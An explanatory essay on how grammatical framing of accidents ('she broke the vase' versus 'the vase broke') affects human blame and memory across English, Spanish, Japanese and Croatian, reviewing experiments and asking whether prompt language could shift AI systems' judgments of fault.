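# Does prompt language change how AI systems assign blame, agency and responsibility?

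## How languages describe accidents, and what blame means

Speakers can report almost any accident in more than one way. Suppose a woman reaches across a table, her sleeve catches a candle, and the candle falls over. A witness might say "she toppled the candle" or "the candle toppled". Both sentences are true, and neither implies that she meant to do it. Experiments on blame have found that the choice between them can affect how harshly people judge her. Languages differ in which version their speakers usually pick.

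People now also ask AI systems, in many languages, who was to blame for a collision, which state started a war, or whether the system itself made a mistake. These systems learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up people's sensitivity to wording. Does an AI system reach the same verdict about the same event when the grammar of the description changes, when the user writes in another language, or when the system reasons in another language before it answers? If not, a Spanish speaker and an English speaker who ask about the same accident could get different answers about who was at fault.

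### Transitive, intransitive and passive

A transitive verb takes a subject and an object, as in "she broke the vase". An intransitive verb takes only a subject, as in "the vase broke". English uses the same verb form in both sentences, and both describe a change in the vase. Linguists call this pairing the causative alternation. *The causative alternation* (Schäfer, 2009) describes it as extremely widespread and probably universal. Not every verb allows both uses. We can say "she murdered him", but "he murdered" can't mean that he was the victim.

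An agentive description makes a person the subject of a transitive verb of change, as in "she broke the vase". A non-agentive description reports the change without a person as its subject, as in "the vase broke". Agentive descriptions can be used for accidents as well as intentional acts, so "she broke the vase" applies whether she stumbled into it or threw it in a tantrum. The transitive verb does suggest that she broke it fairly directly. In one of Schäfer's examples, Floyd tickles Sally, who is holding a glass, and the glass falls. Floyd caused the glass to drop, but English speakers would not say that Floyd dropped it.

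Neither "the vase was broken" nor "the vase broke" mentions a person, but a speaker can add one to the first sentence, which is passive ("the vase was broken by John"), and not to the second ("the vase broke by John"). The same is true of adding a purpose. Kallulli, in *A Unified Analysis of Passives and Anticausatives*, repeats a well-known example: a speaker can say that a boat "was sunk to collect the insurance", but not that it "sank to collect the insurance". Similarly, a ship can be "sunk deliberately" but cannot "sink deliberately". The usual explanation is that the passive's meaning includes an unnamed agent who can have the purpose, while the meaning of "the vase broke" does not.

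Schäfer points out a limit of these tests. Only people have purposes, so the insurance test shows that "the boat sank" doesn't imply a person, but the sentence could still imply a cause such as a storm. The "by" test also counts against causes of that kind, since "the vase was broken by the earthquake" is fine and "the vase broke by the earthquake" is not. But Kallulli notes that "the window cracked from the pressure" is good English, although "the window cracked from John" is not, and concludes that a cause is part of the meaning of such sentences. Linguists have not settled whether it is. This may not matter much for questions of fault, because both sides agree that the unstated cause, if there is one, is not a person.

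Researchers also differ in how they classify the passive. Park (2022), in *The Role of Language in Expressing Agentivity in Caused Motion Events*, counts it as agentive language because it still implies that somebody acted. There is good reason to treat it as a separate category when studying blame, because "mistakes were made" implies that someone made them but lets the speaker avoid saying who.

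### The same accident in Spanish and Japanese

Spanish and Japanese have all three kinds of sentence. Words in brackets are ones that speakers often leave out.

| | English | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentive | She broke the vase | (Ella) rompió el florero | (Kanojo-ga) kabin-o watta |
| Non-agentive | The vase broke | Se rompió el florero | Kabin-ga wareta |
| Passive | The vase was broken | El florero fue roto | Kabin-ga warareta |

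In Spanish, the word *se* marks the non-agentive version. Fernández Soriano (1999), in *Datives in Constructions with Unaccusative Se*, gives the pair *Juan rompió los vasos*, "Juan broke the glasses", and *los vasos se rompieron*, "the glasses broke". *Se* is also the Spanish reflexive pronoun, which is why a 2026 review, *Time in mind*, translates *se rompió el florero* literally as "the vase broke itself". The literal translation sounds strange in English, but to a Spanish speaker the original is the normal way to say that the vase broke.

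Spanish has a further option with no exact English match. A speaker can add the person involved in the dative, the form for "to him" or "to her":

*A Juan se le rompió el coche.*
to Juan / *se* / to-him / broke / the car

Fernández Soriano considers "The car broke on Juan" a close but inexact translation of the Spanish. The English "on Juan" makes him the victim, whereas the Spanish, on this analysis, presents him as responsible for what happened without having directly done it. The Spanish sentence can also mean little more than that the car was his. Kallulli describes a similar range of meanings in Albanian, where one sentence can mean that Ben unintentionally broke a vase, that a vase of Ben's broke, or that a vase broke on him.

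*Se le rompió* counts as non-agentive because the verb agrees with the thing that broke, not with the person. But the pronoun *le* still refers to the person, so a non-agentive description can include whoever was involved. This lets a Spanish speaker identify the person and mark the event as unintended in one short clause. An English speaker who wants to do both usually adds a word such as "accidentally".

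Japanese does the work with pairs of related verbs. *Waru* means to break something and has the past form *watta*; *wareru* means to break in the sense of coming apart, with the past form *wareta*. Little words after the noun show its role:

*Kabin-o watta.* vase-OBJECT / broke: "(she) broke the vase"
*Kabin-ga wareta.* vase-SUBJECT / broke: "the vase broke"

Japanese speakers drop a subject that is clear from context, so *kabin-o watta* ("broke the vase") is a complete sentence even though it doesn't mention the woman. It is still agentive, because *watta* means that someone broke the vase, and the listener understands from context that it was the woman. Speakers can also add an ending that conveys regret, as in *kabin-ga warete shimatta*, roughly "the vase broke, unfortunately".

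These languages all have both agentive descriptions, such as "she broke the vase", and non-agentive ones, such as "the vase broke", but their speakers differ in how often they use each. Park describes English as leaning towards agentive descriptions of events that someone caused, and Japanese, Korean and Spanish as leaning towards non-agentive ones. Frequency affects how a sentence sounds. An English speaker who has just knocked a vase off a shelf and says "the vase broke" can seem to be avoiding blame, whereas *kabin-ga wareta* is a much more ordinary remark in Japanese in the same situation. A translation that is accurate word for word can therefore make a plain statement sound evasive.

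### Cause, responsibility and blame

Responsibility is the judgment that someone is answerable for an outcome. Causing the outcome is not enough, since a storm can cause damage but nobody sensibly holds it responsible. Blame is a negative moral judgment of someone for the outcome, and an excuse can reduce it even when the person remains responsible. Mantler, Schellenberg and Page (2003), in *Attributions for Serious Illness*, give the example of a woman who kills her husband in his sleep. Observers will almost certainly hold her responsible for his death, but they may blame her less, or not at all, once they learn that he had abused her and her children.

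Psychologists have built several models of how people come to blame someone for a bad event. In *The Attribution of Causality*, Shaver (1985) first asks which causes involved human agency, since only those can lead to blame. In the companion chapter *Attributions of Responsibility*, Shaver treats "was responsible for" as a moral judgment that applies only to events involving persons. In this model, observers assign blame last, after weighing anything that might mitigate it.

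Weiner (2018) sorts causes by whether they are inside or outside the person, whether they last, and whether anyone could have controlled them. Of these properties, control bears on fault. When people see a cause as uncontrollable, such as a mental disability that leads someone to fail a hard mathematics exam, they typically assign neither responsibility nor blame.

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as a series of judgments. An observer notices that an event violated a norm, decides whether an agent caused it, and then judges whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the amount of blame depends on the agent's reasons. If not, the observer asks whether the agent should have, and could have, prevented the event.

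The woman with the candle is on the unintentional branch. She caused the fall, and how much blame she gets depends on things like whether she had seen the candle and how easily she could have reached around it. Neither "she toppled the candle" nor "the candle toppled" includes those facts. The grammar could plausibly matter earlier, at the step that links an agent to the event. Malle and colleagues note that without such a link people may feel angry or sad but have no target for blame, and "the candle toppled" doesn't provide one. A listener who already knows whose sleeve it was has less need of the grammar, so if wording still changes the blame in that case, it must do more than identify her.

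Researchers can ask AI systems about the same distinctions. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ask separately how much each person in a story should be held responsible and how much each should be blamed. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader picks one knowing that workers are cleaning inside it. The soldier who carries out the order also knows about the workers, but the general does not. The strike injures the workers. All three contributed to the injuries, but the general can plead ignorance and the soldier can plead obedience to orders, while the platoon leader has neither excuse. A question such as "who is at fault?" doesn't separate responsibility from blame, so two people can answer it differently simply because one was thinking about responsibility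 and the other about blame.

### Language models, prompts and training

The AI systems are language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each point, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, which lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding text). At this stage, the model learns about fault from the many passages in which people accused, excused and apologised, not from a theory of blame supplied by developers.

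A prompt is the request that a user writes to a model, and the prompt language is the language of that request. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model computes each token of its answer from this reasoning as well as from the prompt, so different reasoning can lead to a different verdict. A model can also reason in a language other than the prompt language. If it receives a question in Japanese, reasons in English and replies in Japanese, its reasoning language is English.

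After the first stage of training, a model is good at continuing text but little else, and it may respond to a question with several more questions. Alignment training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. Developers typically show the model sample conversations, have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust it to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If a model responds to "who is at fault?" by cautiously asking for more facts, much of that habit probably comes from alignment training.

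### What changes when someone translates a prompt

It would be convenient if translating a prompt changed the language and nothing else. In practice at least four things change together.

Translating a description of an accident can change its grammar. If "she broke the vase" describes an accident, a Spanish translator can keep the agentive form with *rompió el florero* or choose *se le rompió el florero*, which fits the accident better but is not agentive. Sometimes the target language forces a decision. Kallulli gives the Albanian *vazoja u thye*, which can mean either "the vase broke" or "the vase was broken", so anyone translating it into English has to decide whether to imply that somebody broke it.

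Prompt language also affects which training text most influences the answer. A model uses the same parameters for every language, so it can use something it learned from English in a Spanish answer. But a Spanish prompt makes the model more likely to continue in Spanish, and to draw on the phrases, legal ideas and news accounts that are common in Spanish writing. This hardly matters for a question about a broken vase, but it could matter a great deal for one about a border war if the people on each side have written mostly in their own language and mostly blamed the other side.

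Developers have also generally done more alignment training in English than in most other languages. A low-resource language, one with little text in the training data, is likely to have few sample conversations and rated answers too. A model's cautious habits in English may carry over only partly to such a language.

The last change is in accidental details of wording. "Who is at fault?" might become *¿quién tiene la culpa?* in Spanish, where *culpa* also means guilt. A Japanese translator could write *dare no sekinin ka*, "whose responsibility is it?", or *dare ga warui ka*, "who is in the wrong?", which differ slightly in meaning. Rewording a prompt within English can also change a model's answer, so an experimenter who compares one English prompt with one Japanese prompt cannot tell whether a changed verdict came from Japanese or from the rewording. Adding a second English version gives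 some idea of how much rewording alone changes the verdict. Separating the other three causes takes experiments that vary one of them at a time.

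## How wording changes human blame within one language

Grammar is the easiest part of a prompt's translation to study alone, because an experimenter can vary it within English. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) varied the grammar of a story about a restaurant fire, which 236 Stanford students read in a packet of unrelated surveys. In the story, Mrs. Smith gets up after dinner and her napkin lands on a candle. In the scramble that follows, the candle and then the table fall over, and the tablecloth and carpet catch fire before the staff can put out the flames.

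The agentive version went to 116 students and the non-agentive version to the other 120. Six clauses differed:

| Agentive version | Non-agentive version |
|---|---|
| she flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle | her napkin flopped on the centerpiece candle |
| She had ignited the napkin! | The napkin had ignited! |
| she toppled the candle | the candle toppled |
| [she] ignited the whole tablecloth | the whole tablecloth ignited |
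| she overturned the table | the table overturned |
| [she] ignited the carpet | the carpet ignited |

In both versions, the candle tips over as Mrs. Smith reaches for the napkin, and the table tips over as she jumps back. Readers of either version can infer that she started the fire.

The students rated how much blame she deserved, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The average was 4.83 after the agentive version and 4.01 after the non-agentive one. They also decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay. Changing six clauses from non-agentive to agentive raised the average amount by 36%, from $689 to $935.

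It is hard to tell whether 0.82 of a point is a lot without knowing how much people differ anyway. Psychologists therefore often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their group's average:

*d* = (agentive average − non-agentive average) / standard deviation

The blame ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which makes *d* about a half; Fausey and Boroditsky report 0.53 for blame and 0.52 for the payment. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.53 means that a randomly chosen reader of the agentive version would blame Mrs. Smith more than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. The wording shifted the average noticeably, but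 many people who read "the candle toppled" still blamed her more than some who read "she toppled the candle".

### A fixed blame rating and a video

People might charge Mrs. Smith more simply because they blame her more. To test whether wording also affects the payment directly, Fausey and Boroditsky gave the story to another 179 students, told them that an independent panel had rated her blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8, and asked them only to set the payment. The average payment rose with the panel's rating, from $426 to $615 to $974. But wording still made a difference, with averages of $731 for the agentive version and $578 for the non-agentive one.

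Fausey and Boroditsky conclude that language can affect a penalty even when blame is held constant, so a court could agree on how guilty someone is and still set a different fine because of the phrasing. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it gave students a panel's blame rating without asking how much they themselves blamed her. A student who thought the panel too lenient could have made up for it in the bill.

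In both experiments, readers knew only what they read. Fausey and Boroditsky's third experiment used an event most Americans already knew about. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on national television. The researchers recruited 589 people online, of whom 97% had heard of the incident and 68% had already seen the video. In the agentive report, Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice". In the non-agentive one, "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Some participants only read a report, while others also watched the last six seconds of the performance, either before or after reading.

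Participants divided 100% of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake got 38.8% after the agentive report and 30.5% after the non-agentive one, while chance got 33.9% and 42.9%, respectively. That leaves about 27% for Jackson in both cases, so the agentive wording shifted blame from chance to Timberlake. Watching the video did not detectably change the effect.

Participants also said how much of a $550,000 fine Timberlake should have paid. The average was $88,818 after the agentive report and $57,989 after the non-agentive one. This 53% gap overstates the difference, because more than half of the participants would have fined him nothing under either wording. The share who gave him any fine was 46.7% after the agentive report and 38.5% after the non-agentive one.

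### Replications in English and Croatian

In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments with the original materials. They preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to search for an analysis that gives the desired result. They ran the experiments in English with adults in the United States and in Croatian with students in Croatia. Croatian marks the non-agentive version with *se*, much as Spanish does: *srušila je svijeću* is "she toppled the candle" and *srušila se svijeća* is "the candle toppled".

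The English results nearly matched the originals, but the Croatian ones were much weaker. The replication's effect sizes below come from Posavec (2023), *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a Zagreb master's thesis that followed up on the replication. The last row uses η², the share of the variation in people's answers that the wording accounts for.

| | Original, English | Replication, English | Replication, Croatian |
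|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | *d* = 0.53 | *d* = 0.58 | *d* = 0.18 |
| Payment | *d* = 0.52 | *d* = 0.47 | no effect found |
| Payment, with a panel's rating | η² = 0.03 | η² = 0.04 | no effect found |

Posavec reports that the replication's analysis included 532 people, apparently counting only the Croatian students, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the weak result.

Tonković and colleagues added a question about how active a role Mrs. Smith had played in the fire. Americans rated her role as more active after reading the agentive version in both experiments, but Croatians did so only in the first. In the second Croatian experiment, the wording changed neither how active readers thought her role was nor how much they charged her. This fits the idea that wording affects blame and payment only by changing how strongly readers link the person to the event.

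The gap between the countries may have other explanations. A restaurant with candles on the table may suggest an expensive evening to a Croatian student, and Croatians may not expect a guest to pay for an accident even if the guest was at fault. Posavec tried to avoid these problems by writing thirteen new accident stories, such as one about a red shirt that gets into a white wash and one about a drone that hits a cyclist. Each of 462 Croatian speakers aged 18 to 30 read all thirteen, with the version of each story assigned at random.

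Wording changed blame in four of the thirteen stories, with *d* between 0.18 and 0.31. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the effect is probably real in some of the stories. However, only the drone story passed the stricter test Posavec used to correct for multiple comparisons, and the simple average across all thirteen stories was only about 0.06. Wording had no detectable effect on financial or other punishment in any story.

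Everyone first read a story about a freezer, with six verbs changed between versions, as in the original. Blame ratings were 4.39 for the agentive version and 4.51 for the non-agentive one, a small difference in the unexpected direction. With this many readers, the margin of error on *d* is about ±0.18, so an effect as large as the English one would very likely have shown up.

Posavec's participants may have read the stories differently from the Stanford students. The social media posts that recruited them mentioned blame and punishment, they answered the same two questions thirteen times, and 38% of those who opened the survey never finished it. Any of this could have made them more deliberate or more bored. A bigger gap is that nobody has yet tested the thirteen stories on English speakers, so we can't tell whether the effect is weak in Croatian or whether the story of Mrs. Smith's fire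 produces an unusually strong one. The English evidence for this exact contrast rests heavily on the Mrs. Smith and Timberlake cases.

### Court records, news reports and forum posts

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own words, and their choice may depend on what happened. Fausey and Boroditsky looked at the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which held 197,745 trials between 1674 and 1913. When the record contained "broke it", 76% of cases ended in conviction, compared with 70% when it contained "it broke". For "burned it" and "it burned", the rates were 77% and 57%. In trials for killing, the figures were 65% with "killed" and 56% with "died".

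These figures can't show that the wording caused the verdicts, as Fausey and Boroditsky point out. Witnesses may have been more likely to say "he burned it" when the evidence was that he had. In an arson trial, the jury may have to decide whether he burned it or it burned. "Killed" and "died" are even less comparable, since people also die without anyone killing them. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers have to keep the case the same and assign the description at random, as in the restaurant experiments.

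This question reached a court in 2008, when opponents of the title of a California ballot measure, "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry", asked a judge to change it. The judge refused, ruling that "There is nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs." As a general claim about English, this seems too strong given the restaurant fire results, although a ballot title describes a deliberate legal change rather than an accident.

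*Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) found that US television news uses constructions that obscure responsibility more often for killings by police than for killings by civilians. These include passives, intransitive verbs and nouns made from verbs, such as "shooting". In an online experiment, people who received such language were less likely to hold the officer morally responsible or to demand penalties. This supports the general finding in a much more serious context. It is less direct evidence about the difference between "she broke it" and "it broke", because the wording combines several kinds of grammar, some of which can leave out who fired the shot.

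A much larger collection of everyday accusations comes from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a conflict they were in and readers decide who was in the wrong. Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, collected 22,795 posts in which either the poster or the other party was judged to be in the wrong. They took the verdict from the top-voted comment 18 hours after posting. Software then labelled each verb's agent, roughly whoever does the action, and its patient, whoever or whatever the action affects.

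| Share that referred to the author | Author in the wrong | Other party in the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50.2% | 48.2% |
| Patients | 23.2% | 23.8% |
| Subjects of passive verbs | 37.4% | 45.8% |

Authors whom readers judged to be in the wrong presented themselves as agents slightly more often and as patients slightly less often. This agrees with laboratory findings that people blame doers more than victims. The differences are tiny, though. They are statistically significant because there are so many sentences, but they help little in predicting a verdict. A program that used only a post's length scored 0.55 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and adding the counts of agents and patients raised the score to 0.56. *The blame game* (2023), a later analysis of the same forum, also found agent and patient results consistent with the idea that victims escape blame.

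The passive gap is wider, but in the opposite direction from the one Zhou and colleagues expected. Earlier experiments had suggested that victims seem more responsible when they are the subject of a passive, as in "X was threatened by Y", so the researchers expected authors in the wrong to write more such sentences. Those authors wrote fewer. One example from the paper, "I was removed from the bridal party", suggests why. People to whom others have done unpleasant things will write more sentences like that, and readers will tend to take their side because of what happened, whether or not the grammar influences them.

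The agent count has a similar problem, because it includes sentences such as "I don't want my fiance to take care these freeloaders anymore", in which the poster is the agent of "want" but doesn't change anything. So the forum data aren't a test of agentive descriptions like "she broke the vase". Zhou and colleagues also warn that posters may adjust their pronoun use to look innocent, or write differently because they already feel guilty.

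### A different picture, or a guess about the speaker

Grammar may change how readers picture the event, which could explain why six verbs make people charge Mrs. Smith another $246. Readers of "She toppled the candle" would picture her arm knocking it over, while readers of "The candle toppled" would picture mainly the candle, with her in the background. They would then judge the scene they had imagined. Fausey and Boroditsky mostly write in these terms, arguing that descriptions shape how people interpret what happened.

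Another experiment by Fausey and colleagues, which Posavec summarises, offers some support. English speakers were better at remembering who had been involved in events they had watched if they had first read agentive phrases as part of a task. The phrases primed readers but did not describe the events, so it is hard to see what readers could have learned from them about who was to blame. The support is limited, though, because remembering who did something is different from blaming them for it.

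The other explanation is that readers treat the wording as evidence. When a writer chooses "she ignited the carpet" over "the carpet ignited", a reader may reasonably suppose that the writer thinks Mrs. Smith is responsible. The two kinds of sentence also make different claims. If the table overturned as Mrs. Smith jumped back, a friend could have knocked it over in the panic. "She overturned the table" rules that out and also suggests that she did so directly. On this account, the students who read the agentive version were reasonably responding to slightly stronger evidence against her. Fausey and Boroditsky accept that their participants may have responded to such cues, and note that the two descriptions in a framing experiment often don't carry the same information.

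People who watched the Super Bowl video could see whose hand it was, so uncertainty about who did it can't be the whole explanation. But six seconds of video leave it unclear whether Timberlake meant to do it, and viewers could still have taken a hint about that from the report. The video result also fits poorly with the picture account, because seeing the real event should replace much of the imagined one and so shrink the effect of wording. No reduction was detected, although with roughly 200 people in each condition, a modest one could have been missed.

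Posavec's drone story is similarly ambiguous. In its non-agentive version, the drone heads straight for a cyclist and crashes into the bicycle, so readers can see the drone itself as the culprit. Posavec suggests this is why wording had its largest effect in this story. Readers might picture the drone acting by itself or infer that the writer thinks the controls failed.

Research on the word "victim" offers better evidence that people draw inferences about the speaker. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 2,941 people in the United States. Participants read an invented news report that called one party the victim, or the other party, or neither. They then answered questions about each party, on things like empathy and responsibility, and their answers were combined into a support score from 0 to 6.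 Afterwards they copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most.

In one report, it is undisputed that a police officer shot and injured an unarmed civilian. Readers' support for the civilian averaged 3.78 when the report called the civilian the victim and 3.24 when it called the officer the victim. Neither differed significantly from the 3.56 average with no label. About 30% of readers of the labelled reports cited the victim wording as an influence. Among them, support averaged 4.27 when the civilian was called the victim and 2.99 when the officer was (*d* = 0.88). Among the other readers of the labelled reports, the averages were 3.57 and 3.35, which did not differ significantly.

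The other four experiments, on disputed accusations of sexual or physical assault, showed a similar pattern. Flusberg and colleagues take this to mean that some people treat the label as a signal about who deserves support, while others miss it, distrust it or give more weight to the facts. But participants cited the wording after they had made their judgments. Someone influenced by the label for a different reason, perhaps because it changed how they pictured the shooting, might also copy out the sentence with "victim" in it. Flusberg and colleagues acknowledge this and list other possible mechanisms, including a general tendency to see victims as people who can't do much harm.

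I find the cases where wording backfires more telling.

In an earlier experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, participants read about Christine Blasey Ford's accusation of sexual assault against Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court. When the report called Kavanaugh a victim of false allegations, some participants who didn't cite that wording supported him less. They were more liberal and accepted fewer myths about rape than most other participants. If the label worked only by making readers picture Kavanaugh as a victim, it should have helped him or had no effect. The backlash makes more sense if these readers saw what the writer wanted them to think and rejected it.

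Agentive wording can also soften judgments when it appears in an apology. Posavec describes an experiment by Wang and McGlone (2019) in which people read an apology in either an agentive or a non-agentive form. Those who read the agentive form thought the person was taking more responsibility and felt more regret. They also judged the behaviour to be less harmful and less intentional, although a more vivid picture of someone doing the damage should, if anything, make it look worse. Readers seem to take account of who is talking, since "I broke it" is an admission from the person who broke it, while "she broke it" from someone else is closer to an accusation.

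Inference about the speaker probably explains much of these effects, at least where the wording is conspicuous. It is less clear that it explains the restaurant fire, because few readers would notice "the candle toppled" in the way they notice "victim". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) have begun to test this kind of inference for another subtle pattern, sentences about mathematical ability whose grammar can lead readers to think that boys are naturally better at it. A good test for blame would be to give all readers the same account of Mrs. Smith's fire, but tell some that it came from a neutral witness and others that it came from the restaurant's lawyer. If readers are making inferences about the speaker, "she ignited the carpet" should affect their judgments of blame less when it comes from the lawyer.

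Fausey and Boroditsky suggest another way to separate the explanations: let people describe an event themselves. Someone who watches a candle fall and thinks "it toppled" isn't guessing at another speaker's motives. Speakers of different languages tend to describe the same accident differently, so comparing them could show whether these habits of description affect blame when nobody else supplies the words.

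## Whether speakers of different languages blame differently

If Spanish and Japanese speakers more often say that the vase broke, they may also be slower to blame whoever broke it. Some psychologists have suggested that speakers who usually say "she broke the vase" get into the habit of attending to the person in an accident, which would help them remember who it was and so give them someone to blame. Speakers who usually say "the vase broke" would attend less to the person, forget who it was more often and blame less.

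The evidence for these steps is uneven. Several experiments have compared how speakers of different languages describe accidents and how well they remember who was involved, but fewer have measured attention. Fausey and colleagues compared English and Japanese speakers in 2010 and called it an open question whether different descriptions lead to different blame. Very little research has addressed that question since.

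### Describing and remembering accidents in English and Japanese

*The role of language in eye-witness memory* (Fausey, Long and Boroditsky, 2009) first reported the comparison with Japanese, and the team extended it a year later. The researchers filmed 16 short silent scenes of a man doing something to an object, each in an intentional and an accidental version. In one intentional version, he picks up a pencil, snaps it in half and looks satisfied. In the accidental version, the pencil breaks while he is writing and he throws up his hands in surprise.

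In the 2010 study, 58 English speakers and 22 Japanese speakers watched one version of each scene and typed an answer to "What happened?" Both groups used agentive descriptions, such as saying that the man broke the pencil, for 97% of the intentional acts. For accidents, English speakers used them 69% of the time and Japanese speakers 52%.

Descriptions also varied with the scene. In the 2009 version, speakers of both languages were more likely to say that the man broke the egg than that he broke the pencil. Across all the accidents, scenes that drew more agentive descriptions in one language tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.82. Some answers counted as non-agentive even though they mentioned the man, such as "A guy was writing and his pencil broke."

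For the memory test, 62 Stanford students and 70 students in Tokyo watched the same scenes without describing them. A man in a black shirt appeared in half of the scenes and a man in a white shirt in the other half. The students then saw a third man perform each action and said which of the first two had done it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correct answers | English speakers | Japanese speakers |
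|---|---|---|
| Intentional acts | 71.6% | 70.4% |
| Accidents | 73.1% | 66.1% |

The groups did equally well on intentional acts, so the Japanese students didn't simply have worse memories or take the test less seriously. They did worse only on accidents, which speakers of the two languages also described differently. The gap was 7 percentage points, or about half a scene out of the eight accidents each student saw (*d* = 0.35).

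The statistical support is modest. Psychologists usually accept a difference if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. For the gap between the groups on accidents, that figure was 2.8%, but the researchers counted only differences in the direction they had predicted, which halves it. Counting both directions gives 5.6%, narrowly missing the threshold. The evidence is slightly stronger for the difference in how much each group's memory dropped from intentional acts to accidents, where the figure is about 4% with both directions counted. The 2009 and 2010 papers also appear to use the same 70 Japanese students, so they aren't two independent results.

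### The same test in Spanish

Fausey and Boroditsky had already run this kind of test in 2008 with English speakers, Spanish speakers and 38 bilingual students in California who had learned both languages before age 12. Half of the bilinguals did the experiment in English and half in Spanish. The linguist Mark Liberman set out the results in the Language Log post *Never mind the conclusions, what's the evidence?* (2010).

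| | Stanford, English | University of Chile, Spanish | UC Merced, bilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered who acted intentionally | 80.4% | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Remembered who had the accident | 82.3% | 74.1% | 68.8% |
| Described accidents agentively | 79.2% | 62.5% | 73.0% in English, 63.2% in Spanish |

Like the Japanese students, the Chilean students described accidents less agentively than the Stanford students and were worse at remembering who had been involved. The small difference for intentional acts could easily be due to chance. Fausey and Boroditsky found the same pattern in a fuller English–Spanish study published in 2011.

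The bilinguals could have helped separate the effect of language from the effect of growing up in a particular country. They used agentive descriptions somewhat more often in English than in Spanish, but chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so Fausey and Boroditsky treated them as one group. The researchers did not report the bilinguals' memory scores separately for each language.

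The bilinguals' scores also fit the theory poorly. They reported using Spanish for only about 30% of their daily language, so if Spanish habits weaken memory for who had an accident, the bilinguals should have scored between the other two groups. Instead, they scored lowest. This may be due to chance or to a difference between the universities that has nothing to do with Spanish.

### Language, culture and Liberman's objections

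Liberman was responding partly to a newspaper article in which Boroditsky wrote that such differences between languages have "profound consequences" for memory, blame and punishment. He thought the memory differences were small. He also pointed out that both the Chilean and the Stanford students described most accidents agentively, so it was misleading to suggest that Spanish speakers would normally say the vase broke itself.

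An experimenter can make a memory gap larger or smaller by changing the difficulty of the test. Fausey and Boroditsky used dull events and men who differed mainly in shirt colour, and they kept the delay short because students in a trial run had resorted to guessing after a longer one. Researchers normally make such choices because a test that everyone passes or fails can't reveal a difference between groups. But a gap found under these conditions is weak evidence about whether people would forget who caused a more memorable accident, such as a friend breaking the television.

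Liberman's most serious objection is that students at Stanford and the University of Chile differ in much more than language. Stanford students may be more interested in who is liable for an accident, for example. Adding Japanese speakers helps a little, because Chile and Japan share little culture that the United States lacks. However, the English speakers in both memory comparisons were Stanford students, so anything unusual about them would affect both.

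Fausey and colleagues raised a similar possibility themselves. In some cultures, people may learn not to stare at someone who has just had an embarrassing accident. They would then remember the person less well and might also leave the person out when describing what happened. Politeness would explain both results without language affecting memory. The researchers replied that language is part of culture and that the two can reinforce each other. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the memory gap would remain if only people's grammar changed.

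A priming experiment addresses part of this problem by keeping culture constant. Before taking the memory test, 65 English speakers heard 24 sentences and clicked on a matching picture after each one. The sentences were either all agentive, such as "He burned the toast", or all non-agentive, such as "The toast burned", and none of their verbs described anything in the films. Participants who heard agentive sentences remembered who did what 78.0% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those who heard non-agentive ones.

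The evidence is again weaker than it looks, because chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about 9% of the time. An earlier version of the experiment found a similar gap, 78.1% against 71.5%. Liberman accepted that priming works but found it unsurprising. He noted that unprimed Stanford students had scored about 81% in the matching test, so the non-agentive sentences may have harmed memory more than the agentive ones helped it.

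The priming result also doesn't match the language difference it should explain. The priming sentences affected memory for intentional acts as much as for accidents, whereas Japanese and Spanish speakers did worse only on accidents. A habit of using non-agentive descriptions only for accidents could produce that narrower pattern, but the experiment didn't test this. It shows that language can affect memory for a few minutes in a laboratory, which makes the proposed explanation for the differences between countries more plausible but doesn't establish it.

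### Remembering whether it was an accident

Blame also depends on whether the person acted intentionally. Spanish may help people remember this, according to *Constructing causation in language and memory* (Filipović, 2013). In English, "She dropped the keys" doesn't specify whether she meant to, while Spanish speakers usually mark an accident with *se*. In a recall test, Spanish speakers remembered better than English speakers whether an event had been intentional.

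Testing people who are learning a second language can help show whether this advantage comes from the language they are speaking or from their first one. Filipović (2016), in *Speaking in a second language but thinking in the first language*, tested 28 English speakers learning Spanish and 27 Spanish speakers learning English. They watched five clips of intentional events, five of accidents and ten unrelated clips, and described each one in their second language. After counting letters in a grid for two minutes, they answered questions such as whether what happened to the girl with the blue balloon was accidental or on purpose.

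English speakers who had described the accidents in Spanish got 39% of the answers about them wrong, counting blanks as errors. Spanish speakers who had described them in English got 14% wrong. The two groups did not differ on intentional events. Their memory of the accidents therefore followed their first language rather than the language they had used to describe them.

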